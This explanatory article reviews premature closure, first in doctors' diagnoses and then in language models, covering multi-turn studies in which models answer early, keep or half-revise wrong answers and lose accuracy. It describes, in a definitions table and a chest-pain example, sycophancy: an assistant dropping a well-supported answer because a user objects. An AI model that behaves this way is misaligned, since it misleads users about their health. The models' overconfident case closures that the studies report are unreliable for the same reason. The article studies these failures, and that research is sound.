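# Premature closure in multi-turn language model reasoning, and how to reopen a settled answer

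## What premature closure means for doctors and for language models

Premature closure is a medical term for accepting a diagnosis before the available evidence justifies it, and then giving too little further thought to the alternatives. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2019) describes a tendency to stop searching before fully verifying the diagnosis. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) adds that the doctor then considers alternatives less. Researchers have since applied the term to language models. For example, *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines it as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty.

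Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chat assistant that he has had a burning pain behind his breastbone since dinner and feels sweaty. The assistant replies that he has acid reflux and recommends an antacid. Later that night, at a clinic, he types in a blood test result showing that his troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is well above the normal range.

The assistant can fail this man in three ways. First, it may have answered too soon. Burning pain after a meal fits reflux, but it can also fit a heart attack, and reflux does not explain the sweating. The assistant did not ask about the sweating or a possible heart attack.

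The model may also keep its answer when new evidence counts against it. After seeing the high troponin result, it correctly notes that hard exercise can also raise troponin, but it repeats the advice about antacids without asking whether the man has exercised.

A model may also revise its stated answer while still building on the old one. For example, it writes that the result points to the heart and thanks the man for the correction, but then gives him a plan for reflux: sleep propped up, avoid spicy food and book a routine appointment. We can call such traces of a rejected interpretation "residue".

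These failures can occur separately. An assistant that answered too soon may still switch properly when the troponin result arrives, and one that had good reason for its first answer may cling to it afterwards. The failures need different remedies, because asking more questions at the start does nothing about residue. Strictly, premature closure means accepting an answer too soon and then neglecting the alternatives. The remedy for that neglect is to reopen the answer, which means weighing it against the alternatives again, whether or not it then changes.

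### How a model's answer becomes part of its input

A language model takes in a text, calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, adds one, and repeats. A chat assistant appears to remember the conversation because the model receives the earlier messages as input each time. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, the developer's program sends the earlier messages again, including the model's own replies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, can also store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The earlier text still counts as input, and OpenAI bills for it as such.

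So when the man reports his troponin, the model reads a transcript with three parts: his complaint (*u*₁), its own reply about reflux (*a*₁) and the blood result (*u*₂). Its next reply depends on all three. How much should *a*₁ matter? The model produced it from *u*₁ without examining the man, so *a*₁ contains no information about his heart that *u*₁ lacked. If H stands for "he is having a heart attack", then sound reasoning requires

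P(H | *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂) = P(H | *u*₁, *u*₂).

In words, the diagnosis should come out the same with the earlier reply in view or deleted. Nothing in the way a model generates text guarantees this. (An earlier reply can help legitimately when it contains useful working, such as a long calculation, because the model need not do the work again.)

The transcript is also easy to alter. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers can write Claude's earlier replies themselves and send them under the assistant's label. An experimenter can therefore plant a wrong answer, remove one, or attribute it to somebody else, and compare what the model does next.

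Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the reply that the user sees. Systems differ in whether they keep this reasoning in context on later turns. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it depends on the model, and OpenAI offers a setting that carries the reasoning forward on models that support this. If the reasoning is dropped, a model may have its earlier conclusion about reflux in context without the doubts it wrote down before reaching it.

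### Confidence as a probability

A model's confidence in an option is the probability it gives that option. For example, Anthropic's guide includes a question that asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three lettered choices. The developer limits the model to a single token (the unit of text a model produces), and the model answers C. If it gave C a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.05, its confidence in C was 0.90. A written statement such as "I am 90% sure" is different, because the model generates it like any other sentence and it need not match the probability.

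Doctors can keep similar figures. In *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (2013), the neurologist David Newman-Toker proposed that doctors attach a percentage to every diagnosis, with 51–75% meaning "likely" and 91–99% meaning "definite". Over time, they would compare these estimates with what their patients turned out to have.

We can use such a figure to check whether the assistant has given new evidence the right weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it starts with 0.70 on reflux, 0.20 on a heart attack and 0.10 on everything else, and that a raised troponin is twenty times as likely with a heart attack as with any of the rest. Multiplying 0.20 by 20 and rescaling so the total is 1 gives about 0.83 for the heart attack and 0.15 for reflux. If the assistant still gives reflux 0.70 after seeing the raised troponin, it has not used the test result.

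### Neighbouring terms

Several other words describe ways of going wrong with an answer, and writers often run them together.

| Term | What it means | In the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | Accepting an answer before the evidence justifies it, and giving too little further thought to alternatives | The assistant settles on reflux and asks nothing about the heart |
| Anchoring | Adjusting too little from a first impression when new information arrives | After the troponin result, confidence in reflux falls only from 0.70 to 0.60 |
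| Confirmation bias | Looking for, or reading, evidence in a way that favours an answer already held | The assistant asks whether antacids have helped before, but not whether the pain spreads to the arm |
| Overconfidence | More confidence than one's rate of being right supports | The assistant gives 0.95 to answers of a kind that prove right 70% of the time |
| Sycophancy | Shifting towards what a user says or seems to want, without sufficient evidence | The assistant suspects the heart, but agrees on reflux once the man says he hates hospitals |

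The medical literature does not consistently distinguish premature closure from anchoring. One summary on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US federal health agency, defines premature closure as diagnosing on incomplete information and anchoring as failing to reconsider in the face of conflicting information. That is close to the difference between answering too soon and keeping an answer against the evidence. Yet a primer on the same site lists "anchoring heuristic (premature closure)" as a single entry.

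Confirmation bias is harder to separate from premature closure in practice. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* treats anchoring as a starting point that can lead a doctor either to stop searching (premature closure) or to spend time on selected information that supports the first impression (confirmation bias). The time a doctor spends might therefore distinguish the two, but when Al Essa and colleagues found that medical students read faster after an early misleading detail, they conceded that confirmation bias could have produced the same pattern.

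Premature closure is also hard to distinguish from confirmation bias in models. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a puzzle in which someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and must choose whether to walk or drive. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there. Models overwhelmingly recommend walking, and then justify it. This looks like confirmation bias, but a model that stopped thinking after "100 metres" might write much the same text. Jo also looked for signs of the commitment in one model's internal activity before it answered. The evidence is preliminary because the readings depended heavily on how Jo worded the question put to the probe.

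Researchers also dispute whether premature closure is a bias at all. Al Essa and colleagues think it is not. They see it as a consequence of the confidence a doctor places in an early, misleading hypothesis, and they blame the misleading information. Norman (2026), in a reply titled *The stories the data can tell*, agrees and argues that the student's response is rational. To the student, a detail that the experimenters planted as a distraction is one more clinical finding, and a rational diagnostician changes probabilities in light of findings. A purely statistical system given the same cases would also move towards the wrong disease, but its answer would not depend on whether the detail came early or late. Norman's argument therefore implies that reasoning is at fault when the answer depends on the order of the evidence and only the content should matter.

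### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the troponin had come back normal and the man really did have reflux. The assistant's early answer would have been correct, but it may still have been premature, because the assistant ignored the sweating and asked no questions. Judging the answer by the outcome would miss this, and people do judge by the outcome. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to list the cognitive biases in eight written cases. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one, and they did not agree on which biases were present. *Kairos in diagnostics* (Hofmann and Wiesing, 2024) states the sounder rule that a diagnostic decision should be judged by the knowledge available when the doctor made it.

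Neglect of alternatives also occurs when the initial answer is correct. In a randomised simulator trial, *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, doctors who received a diagnosis in advance asked fewer questions, whether that diagnosis was right or wrong.

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tests whether models have grounds for closing a case separately from whether they name the right cause. Models read the files of real accident, defect and outage investigations piece by piece, then either closed each case or left it open. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, named the right cause in 84% of the test cases, but in 91% of its answers it presented as established what the evidence only suggested. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. The researchers then removed the items on which a conclusion rested, and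 compared the effect with that of removing the same number of other items. Removing the supporting items lowered Gemini's rate of closing by only 7 points more than removing the others did, compared with 26 points more for a small model that the team had trained on worked investigations.

Deciding quickly is not in itself an error. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a small model, Qwen3-4B, at intermediate points in its reasoning and made it answer. Its predicted answer changed in only 32% of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Stopping it once the answer had settled reduced accuracy only slightly. In that setting, an early decision mostly saves computation. Staal, Alsma and colleagues caution that slower reasoning is not necessarily more accurate among doctors either.

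An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a well-supported answer because the user objects. Suppose it has seen the troponin result and advised the man to go to an emergency department at once. He replies that his brother had the same pain, that it was reflux, and that the assistant is wrong. The assistant should keep its answer, because the brother's history is very little evidence about this man's heart and the man's insistence adds none. Briefly reconsidering the question is harmless, and may even be polite, as long as the answer still follows the evidence.

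A doctor with a collapsing patient cannot wait, and a model that may return only one letter has to choose an answer. Hofmann and Wiesing point out that doctors can reach a diagnosis too late as well as too early. An early diagnosis often leaves time before treatment, but nobody can recover the time lost to a late one. The solution is to act on an answer without treating it as certain.

Newman-Toker describes a real case in which doctors made a forced choice and then closed on it prematurely. A man of 44 had masses in his brain, and a biopsy showed evidence of vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels. Newman-Toker considers it reasonable that the doctors adopted this as a working diagnosis and treated it, because untreated vasculitis can lead to strokes. Over the following months, the chart and the doctors came to treat the provisional diagnosis as certain. Scans showed the masses growing,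 but the patient felt better on steroids, which also relieve the swelling around a tumour. He had glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The doctors' mistake was to treat vasculitis as settled when the scans were evidence against it.

Answering early or firmly is therefore a mistake only when the evidence available at the time did not justify the answer or the confidence placed in it.

### Two kinds of change

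Getting a model to change its answers more often is therefore not an improvement in itself, because the model may change right answers to wrong ones (harmful flips) as well as wrong answers to right ones (helpful revisions). Researchers need to count the two separately, because they can cancel out in the total score. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right both before and after a challenge may have changed nothing, or it may have made 20 helpful revisions and 20 harmful flips.

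The same problem arises when a model decides whether to answer. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests when models conclude that something is false because a record does not mention it. The study separates over-closure, where the model gives a firm "no" that the record does not support, from under-closure, where it stays undecided although the record is complete. Prompting models to abstain reduced over-closure by increasing under-closure, so the prompt would seem successful if only over-closure were measured.

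For revisions the trade can be written down. Let *a* be the share of initial answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that a second look corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

*r*(1 − *a*) − *f a*.

A second look improves accuracy only if *r*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that starts at 50% accuracy needs to correct wrong answers at only a slightly higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 80% it has to correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate it spoils right ones, and at 95% more than nineteen times.

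## Premature closure in medical diagnosis

Researchers began counting premature conclusions in the 1980s. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave three written case abstracts to medical students, residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) and physicians, and asked for a complete and precise list of each patient's problems. Raters looked for premature closure in the lists. Al Essa and colleagues call this an indirect measure because the raters inferred closure from incomplete lists. For example, a student who wrote "stomach ulcer" and left out the patient's weight loss would seem to have stopped looking after identifying the ulcer.

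Premature closure occurred often, the raters agreed well on where it occurred, and it seemed equally common at every level of training. Some researchers, however, expect it to increase with experience. Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, write that physicians become less willing to reconsider a diagnosis as they rely more on mental shortcuts.

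Two of the three researchers then studied real patients. In *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986) used a computer-based algorithm to audit 35 case records. In 24, the diagnostic conclusion seemed unjustified in a way characteristic of premature closure. These conclusions went unquestioned by other physicians and affected later decisions about diagnosis and treatment. The vasculitis diagnosis in Newman-Toker's brain tumour case became settled in much the same way. Closure can therefore spread through the record when a second doctor reads the first one's conclusion as an established fact.

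Lists and records don't show what a doctor was thinking. If an item is missing, the doctor may never have considered it, or may have rejected it without writing it down.

### The review of 100 diagnostic errors

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), a review by Graber, Franklin and Gordon, made premature closure prominent. They collected 100 errors involving internists (specialists in adult medicine) from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. For each case they examined the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths.

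They sorted the contributing factors into "no fault", system-related and cognitive. Seven cases had only no-fault factors. In the other 93, they identified 548 system-related or cognitive factors, an average of 5.9 per case. System-related factors, such as inefficient processes and poor communication, contributed to 65 of the 100 errors. Cognitive factors contributed to 74, so at least 46 cases involved both.

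*Diagnostic errors by medical students* explains that the review's scheme divides cognitive errors into faulty knowledge, poor information gathering and faulty synthesis, which means putting the information together badly. Faulty synthesis was the most common cognitive problem. Within it, Graber and colleagues found that premature closure was the single most common cause of error. They judged premature closure by whether the doctor had neglected reasonable alternatives. Faulty knowledge was uncommon, accounting for around 3% of cases in the review according to Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*.

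The review found almost six factors per case, so it does not show that premature closure alone produced the errors, though later papers often repeat that closure is the most common cause of diagnostic error. The review also included no correct diagnoses. Doctors stop considering alternatives in cases they get right too, and without knowing how often, nobody can calculate how much closure raises the risk of error.

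A review of wrong diagnoses alone cannot show whether errors are more common when closure occurs. Suppose doctors make 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong, and closure occurs in 60 of the wrong ones. If closure also occurs in 540 of the 900 right ones, 10% of diagnoses are wrong both with closure (60 of 600) and without it (40 of 400). If it occurs in only 180 of the right ones, 25% of diagnoses with closure are wrong (60 of 240), against about 5% of those without (40 of 760). In both cases, the review would find closure in 60 of the 100 errors.

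### Judging closure when the outcome is known

Another weakness of reviews of past errors is that the reviewers know how the case ended. Graber's definition of diagnostic error, which AHRQ (the US agency behind the PSNet site) reproduces, covers delayed, wrong and missed diagnoses "as judged from the eventual appreciation of more definitive information". Using later information is a reasonable way to decide whether a diagnosis was wrong, but a poor way to judge the reasoning behind it. As *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains, reviewers who know the outcome overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time. In the chest-pain case, a reviewer who knows that the man had a heart attack will see his sweating as an obvious clue, while one who knows that he had reflux may hardly notice it.

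This effect can be large. In a survey by Zwaan and colleagues, physicians reported about twice as many biases when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis. The increase for individual biases ranged from 73% to 125%. The physicians' agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

The raters in the 1985 study agreed well and the physicians in the survey did not, probably because their tasks differed. Voytovich and colleagues had their raters look for a particular kind of error in a written list, whereas the physicians had to choose among overlapping labels to describe how a whole case was handled. Premature closure may be fairly easy to recognise when researchers define it in advance, but hard to tell from anchoring or confirmation bias when they don't.

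Hindsight also affects more elaborate reviews. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* analysed 30 emergency department cases and identified 25 kinds of bias on 168 occasions, typically five or six per case. Anchoring appeared in 16 cases and premature closure in 10. In the analysts' ordering of the biases, anchoring came early (average position 1.69) and closure later (3.89). Plausibly, a doctor first fixes on an impression and then stops looking. But the analysts already knew that the diagnoses had failed, and the survey suggests that they would have found fewer biases if the same cases had ended well.

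### A randomised experiment with a misleading detail

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers decide in advance what evidence each doctor receives. Al Essa and colleagues used one to study how misleading information leads to a wrong diagnosis. People should spend less time on the rest of the case if the information makes them settle early, and more if it leaves them undecided between two diagnoses.

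The participants were 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates, with an average age of about 20. They diagnosed 12 written cases that two internists had prepared from real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each case had one version without a misleading detail, one with the detail at the beginning, and one with it at the end. The researchers call this detail a "salient distracting finding", meaning a striking piece of information that points towards another disease. Every student saw each case only once, with four cases in each version.

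The history, physical examination and laboratory tests appeared on separate screens, and the software timed each one. At the end of the case, the student typed the most likely diagnosis. Two judges gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. They also marked whether each wrong answer was one the misleading detail would suggest.

In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has persistent upper abdominal pain, which he attributes to stress over his divorce and a loss of clients. He had surgery for prostate cancer five years ago and has had no recent checks for it. He has also had an ulcer, smokes 40 cigarettes a day and has drunk heavily. On the next screen, the examination findings are spider naevi (small clusters of widened blood vessels) on his chest, a liver with an irregular surface, swollen ankles and shrunken testicles. His liver enzymes and bilirubin are raised.

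The correct diagnosis is liver cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, which fits the drinking, the spider naevi, the shrunken testicles and the irregular liver. The judges accepted "cirrhosis" as correct, gave half credit for "liver abnormality", and counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error prompted by the misleading detail. That error is understandable, because cancer that has spread to the liver can also make its surface irregular, and men often become impotent after prostate surgery, as this patient had. To avoid it, a student needs to know that the spider naevi and the history of drinking favour cirrhosis.

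The misleading detail lowered accuracy wherever it appeared:

| Version of the case | Average accuracy | Share of answers that fitted the misleading detail | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading detail | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
| Detail at the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |
| Detail at the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |

The students did not simply become confused and guess at random. Answers that fitted the detail more than doubled. (The paper describes the increase as around 60%, which does not match the averages it reports.)

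The students read significantly faster with the detail than without it, but only when it came at the beginning. Reading time fell by about 11%, or some nine seconds on a case as long as the lawyer's. The drop was largest in the physical examination, where time per word fell from 0.486 to 0.410 seconds. In the lawyer's case, this is the screen that describes the spider naevi and the irregular liver. The students also read the history faster, but the differences in the laboratory section were not significant. Competing diagnoses should lengthen reading time, but there was no sign of this.

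Al Essa and colleagues conclude that premature closure can be observed directly. Their results fit that conclusion but have several limitations. The difference in accuracy between early and late misleading details was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that an early detail reduces accuracy more. The researchers compared reading times for each misleading version with those for the plain one, but reported no direct comparison between early and late. They also compared averages across the versions without testing whether the students who read a case quickly were the ones who got it wrong.

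The students also gave no diagnosis until the end, so the researchers had to infer that a student who read quickly had already settled on an answer and was not reading on to confirm a first guess. Asking for a diagnosis partway through would help. *Swapping Horses Midstream* (Eva, Link and colleagues, 2010) asked 256 practising physicians for an initial impression halfway through the case of a patient with possible heart disease, then asked further questions at the end. *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy* (Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues, 2017) gave its 75 participants inconsistent information to react to midway through their cases.

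The instructions may also have encouraged closure. They told the students to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as quickly as possible without compromising accuracy, and they said that "the first impression is often correct". Al Essa and colleagues accept that this could have enlarged the effects. Experienced doctors might respond differently from students, although earlier experiments with residents produced similar patterns of accuracy and error.

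Norman reports using AI to confirm that, in the cirrhosis case, a purely statistical diagnosis also shifts towards the misleading disease. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of closure. The reading times are better evidence, because calculating probabilities gives no reason to read the physical examination faster. The difference in reading time is about a twentieth of a second per word.

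### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge?

If premature closure is a habit of thought, doctors might be able to train themselves out of it. Croskerry (2003) took this view in *The importance of cognitive errors in diagnosis and strategies to minimize them*, disagreeing with what he described as a prevailing pessimism. He listed the ways doctors' thinking tends to go wrong and proposed strategies for "cognitive debiasing". The main one was metacognition, which means stepping back from the immediate problem to examine one's own thinking.

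The case for such training assumes that faulty thinking contributes to many diagnostic errors. The 2005 review, which found cognitive factors in 74 of 100 cases, supports this. Researchers who stress knowledge mostly dispute what the finding explains. Mamede and colleagues accept that such reviews show what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning, but argue that the reviews do not make clear why it went wrong.

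The next premise, which medical teachers still rely on, is that the doctors usually knew enough to get the diagnosis right. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new residents, Ginsburg (2025) attributes medical errors largely to cognitive errors rather than lack of knowledge, and *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* does much the same.

Mamede and colleagues question this premise with an example from the 2005 review. A patient had a persistently high white blood cell count because of myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder. The doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can also raise the count. The reviewers classified the mistake as overestimating the usefulness of a finding. But a doctor may overestimate this finding because they know of the syndrome but not that it can raise the count, so the mistake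 could also be classified as a lack of knowledge.

Mamede and colleagues tested the role of knowledge in an experiment with 62 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands. The residents first judged suggested diagnoses for one of two sets of cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled diseases they had just seen but had different causes. For example, one set included inflammatory bowel disease, and one of the new cases resembled it but was coeliac disease. Having just seen a similar disease can produce availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. Finally, the residents had at most two seconds to decide whether each of a series of findings belonged to a disease. The researchers used their scores on the findings that distinguish the disease from similar ones to split the residents into a higher-knowledge and a lower-knowledge half.

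On the four cases where bias was likely, the lower-knowledge residents gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.97 times, and the higher-knowledge residents 0.35 times. On the other four cases, the two groups did not differ significantly. These results suggest that specific knowledge protects against bias, but they are not conclusive. The researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so the better-informed residents may have differed in other ways. Within the lower-knowledge group, the increase in mistakes after exposure to a similar disease (from 0.61 to 0.97) was not quite statistically significant.

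The residents spent longer on the cases where bias was likely, about 79 seconds compared with 76. Al Essa and colleagues found the opposite with their students. One experiment misled people through an earlier patient and the other through a detail in the case itself, so both results may be right. If so, misleading information does not always cause errors by making people stop early.

The case for training also depends on closure having a general form that doctors can learn to recognise in any disease. The 1985 finding that closure was equally common at all levels of training fits this well, because more training should have reduced closure if missing knowledge were the cause. But years of training may be a poor measure of the relevant knowledge. The two groups of Dutch residents had almost the same clinical experience (3.3 and 3.5 years on average) and reported similar familiarity with the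 diseases, yet they differed in how well they could tell similar diseases apart. The disagreement among the physicians Zwaan and colleagues surveyed also counts against the premise, since it is hard to teach people to recognise a bias that physicians cannot agree on.

Finally, recognising a bias has to help a doctor avoid it. Ginsburg considers the evidence on this mixed but tending to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures", while Norman sees little evidence that teaching people to recognise specific biases reduces diagnostic errors. They may disagree partly because of those measures, since a doctor can learn to name a bias without making better diagnoses. *10 tips for clinical educators* cites an experiment by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases did significantly better than others on five cases. But the experimenters had built common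 biases into those cases, and it was a quasi-experiment, which generally means that students were not randomly assigned to receive the teaching. Trials of checklists and of structured reflection test more practical versions of the idea.

Researchers who stress knowledge instead argue that a misleading detail suggests a diagnosis, and the doctor becomes confident and stops looking because they don't know which findings would count against it. If they are right, training doctors to examine their own thinking would not address the cause. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) adds that both commonly recognised kinds of thinking depend on knowledge, since fast recognition draws largely on experience and slow analysis applies formal knowledge. Slowing down therefore can't make up for facts the doctor never learned.

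The 2026 experiment by Al Essa and colleagues does not show whether premature closure comes from confidence or missing knowledge, because it measured neither the students' confidence nor their knowledge of the diseases. Their claim that closure follows from confidence therefore goes beyond their data. The accuracy figures do suggest how much each explanation could account for. Students averaged only 0.27 out of 1 without any misleading detail, so most of the lost marks had nothing to do with the detail. Missing knowledge is the most likely reason, given how early the students were in their training. An early misleading detail lowered the average by a further 0.16. Reopening the answer might recover those marks, because students had earned them on the same cases when nothing misled them.

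The two explanations are compatible. A doctor who has stopped looking will not notice the spider naevi, and looking again will not help a doctor who doesn't know what they mean. Reopening a diagnosis helps when the doctor has the relevant knowledge, or can obtain it, but has not yet applied it.

### What carries over to language models

Like a doctor, a language model can fix on an early hypothesis and give too little weight to later information. Researchers can therefore borrow the designs of medical studies, planting a misleading detail, changing its position, and asking for an answer partway through. Al Essa and colleagues had to show different students different versions of each case, because a student would remember a case they had already seen. A model that starts each conversation with no record of the others can receive every version of the same case many times. If it gives the right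 diagnosis without the misleading detail and the wrong one with it, missing knowledge does not fully explain the error.

Hindsight can also bias judgments of a model's conversations. A fair judge would see only the evidence the model had at each point, and would review conversations that ended well as well as those that ended badly.

Saved effort explains premature closure less easily in language models than in doctors. A doctor who stops early avoids some hard thinking and gets to the next patient sooner. A model does not get tired or have other patients waiting, and a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word of a case whether or not it has already given an answer. We therefore can't tell from its time per word whether it has settled on one. The length of its written reasoning is closer to the time a doctor spends on a case, but short reasoning may only mean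 that the question was easy.

Models also have a source of commitment that the medical experiments did not examine, because a model's earlier answer is in its context each time it replies. The students typed one diagnosis per case, at the end, and never had to reread it. A model is more like the physicians in the anaemia study, who found a colleague's conclusion in the record and accepted it. A doctor will remember having made a diagnosis, but a model can be rerun on the same case without its earlier answer, which separates the effect of the early evidence from the effect of having already answered.

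## Answering before the evidence is in

People often ask a chat assistant for something, look at the first attempt, and then add the details they left out. To study this, researchers take a problem with a known answer, split it into pieces, and reveal one piece per turn. They can then record when the model first answers and whether and how it changes that answer as it receives the remaining pieces.

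### Splitting one task across several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions from existing tests into pieces they call shards. In one school maths problem, the first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the shards arrive in that order, a model that answers after the fourth will probably say three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

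Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It held all the shards and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation, so a model that asked a good question could get the missing fact. The researchers did not warn the tested models that details were missing. The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and commands to other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents. The final version, which Laban and colleagues published in 2026, covers 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

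Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. The drops averaged 39%, each measured relative to the model's score on the whole instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 97.4 to 68.1 on Python functions (a 30% drop) and from 97.3 to 43.8 on database queries (55%).

The rewording explains little of this drop, since models that received all the shards at once as a bulleted list kept 95.1% of their original score. The scoring also favoured the split conversations, because a model could answer at every turn and the researchers counted its best attempt.

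Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They measured ability, which they call "aptitude", as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and "unreliability" as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model's average falls from 90 to 60. If it has lost ability, it may now fail four instructions out of ten every time. If it has lost reliability, it may still solve nine of the ten, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten. The results were closer to lost reliability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

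This measure of ability is generous. On a task scored only as right or wrong, a model that drops from ten successes in ten runs to three keeps its full aptitude score. Still, a model that solves a split problem in three of ten runs must have the knowledge it needs, so the other seven runs fail because of how the conversation went.

### Does the early answer cause the failure?

Laban and colleagues sorted the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and it rose with each later fifth to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4. These figures cover only Python functions and maths, because on the other four tasks models mostly attempted an answer straight away. There are exceptions to the pattern, although Laban and colleagues describe it as holding for every model. For example, DeepSeek-R1's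 score fell from 66.4 to 50.2 between the fourth fifth and the last.

The scoring cannot explain the pattern, since models that answered early had more attempts, which should have helped them. But nobody assigned the models to answer early or late. A model may be more likely to ask a question when a problem is obviously missing information, and those problems may be easier.

The researchers suspect that a model that answers early fills the gaps with wrong assumptions and then builds on them. Consistent with this, database queries, programs and summaries grew longer with each new attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than correct ones written from the whole instruction. But models also neglected the middle of the conversation, which can cause failures even without an early answer. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of the citations went to the last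 batch and only 8% each to the second and third.

A more direct test is to remove the model's earlier replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations on the same six tasks, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures (51%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. Averaged over all tasks and models, the score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, whereas splitting had lowered the five models' scores by 0.14 to 0.22. Deleting the replies helped greatly with commands to other software but lowered scores on Python functions, where earlier replies may contain useful work. Early answers therefore seem to cause some of the failures, but the average loss has other causes too.

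### What the repairs recovered

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding the model what the user had said, using four of the tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All shards in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Shards split across turns | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Split, with every turn repeating the earlier shards | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Split, with a recap of all shards at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

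The final recap recovered about half of the loss, but the recap message also included a statement that the model's earlier solutions were wrong, so we can't tell how much the restated facts contributed. A final recap is also hard to use in a real conversation, where nobody knows which turn will be the last. Repeating the shards at every turn avoids this problem, but it recovered only 18% of the loss for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini.

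The recap contained the same facts as the single message of shards, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap. The main difference is that the recap came at the end of the old conversation. This supports the researchers' advice that users ask the model to consolidate everything said so far, then take that text to a new conversation.

Two simpler fixes helped very little. Adding a sentence telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask questions, raised its average from 59.1 to 60.2. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, made single answers much more consistent. But in split conversations, unreliability was still about 30 points with the temperature at zero for both the user and the assistant, because a one-word difference early on can change the rest of a conversation.

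### Newer models

The original experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated it on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python.

Li and colleagues tested two even newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, alongside the much older GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered scores by 0.137 for Luna, 0.164 for Grok and 0.193 for GPT-4o. Luna's loss was about 29% smaller than GPT-4o's, but Luna still did clearly worse when the same facts came in pieces. These losses can't be compared directly with those in the original experiment, where GPT-4o lost about 0.28 under different settings.

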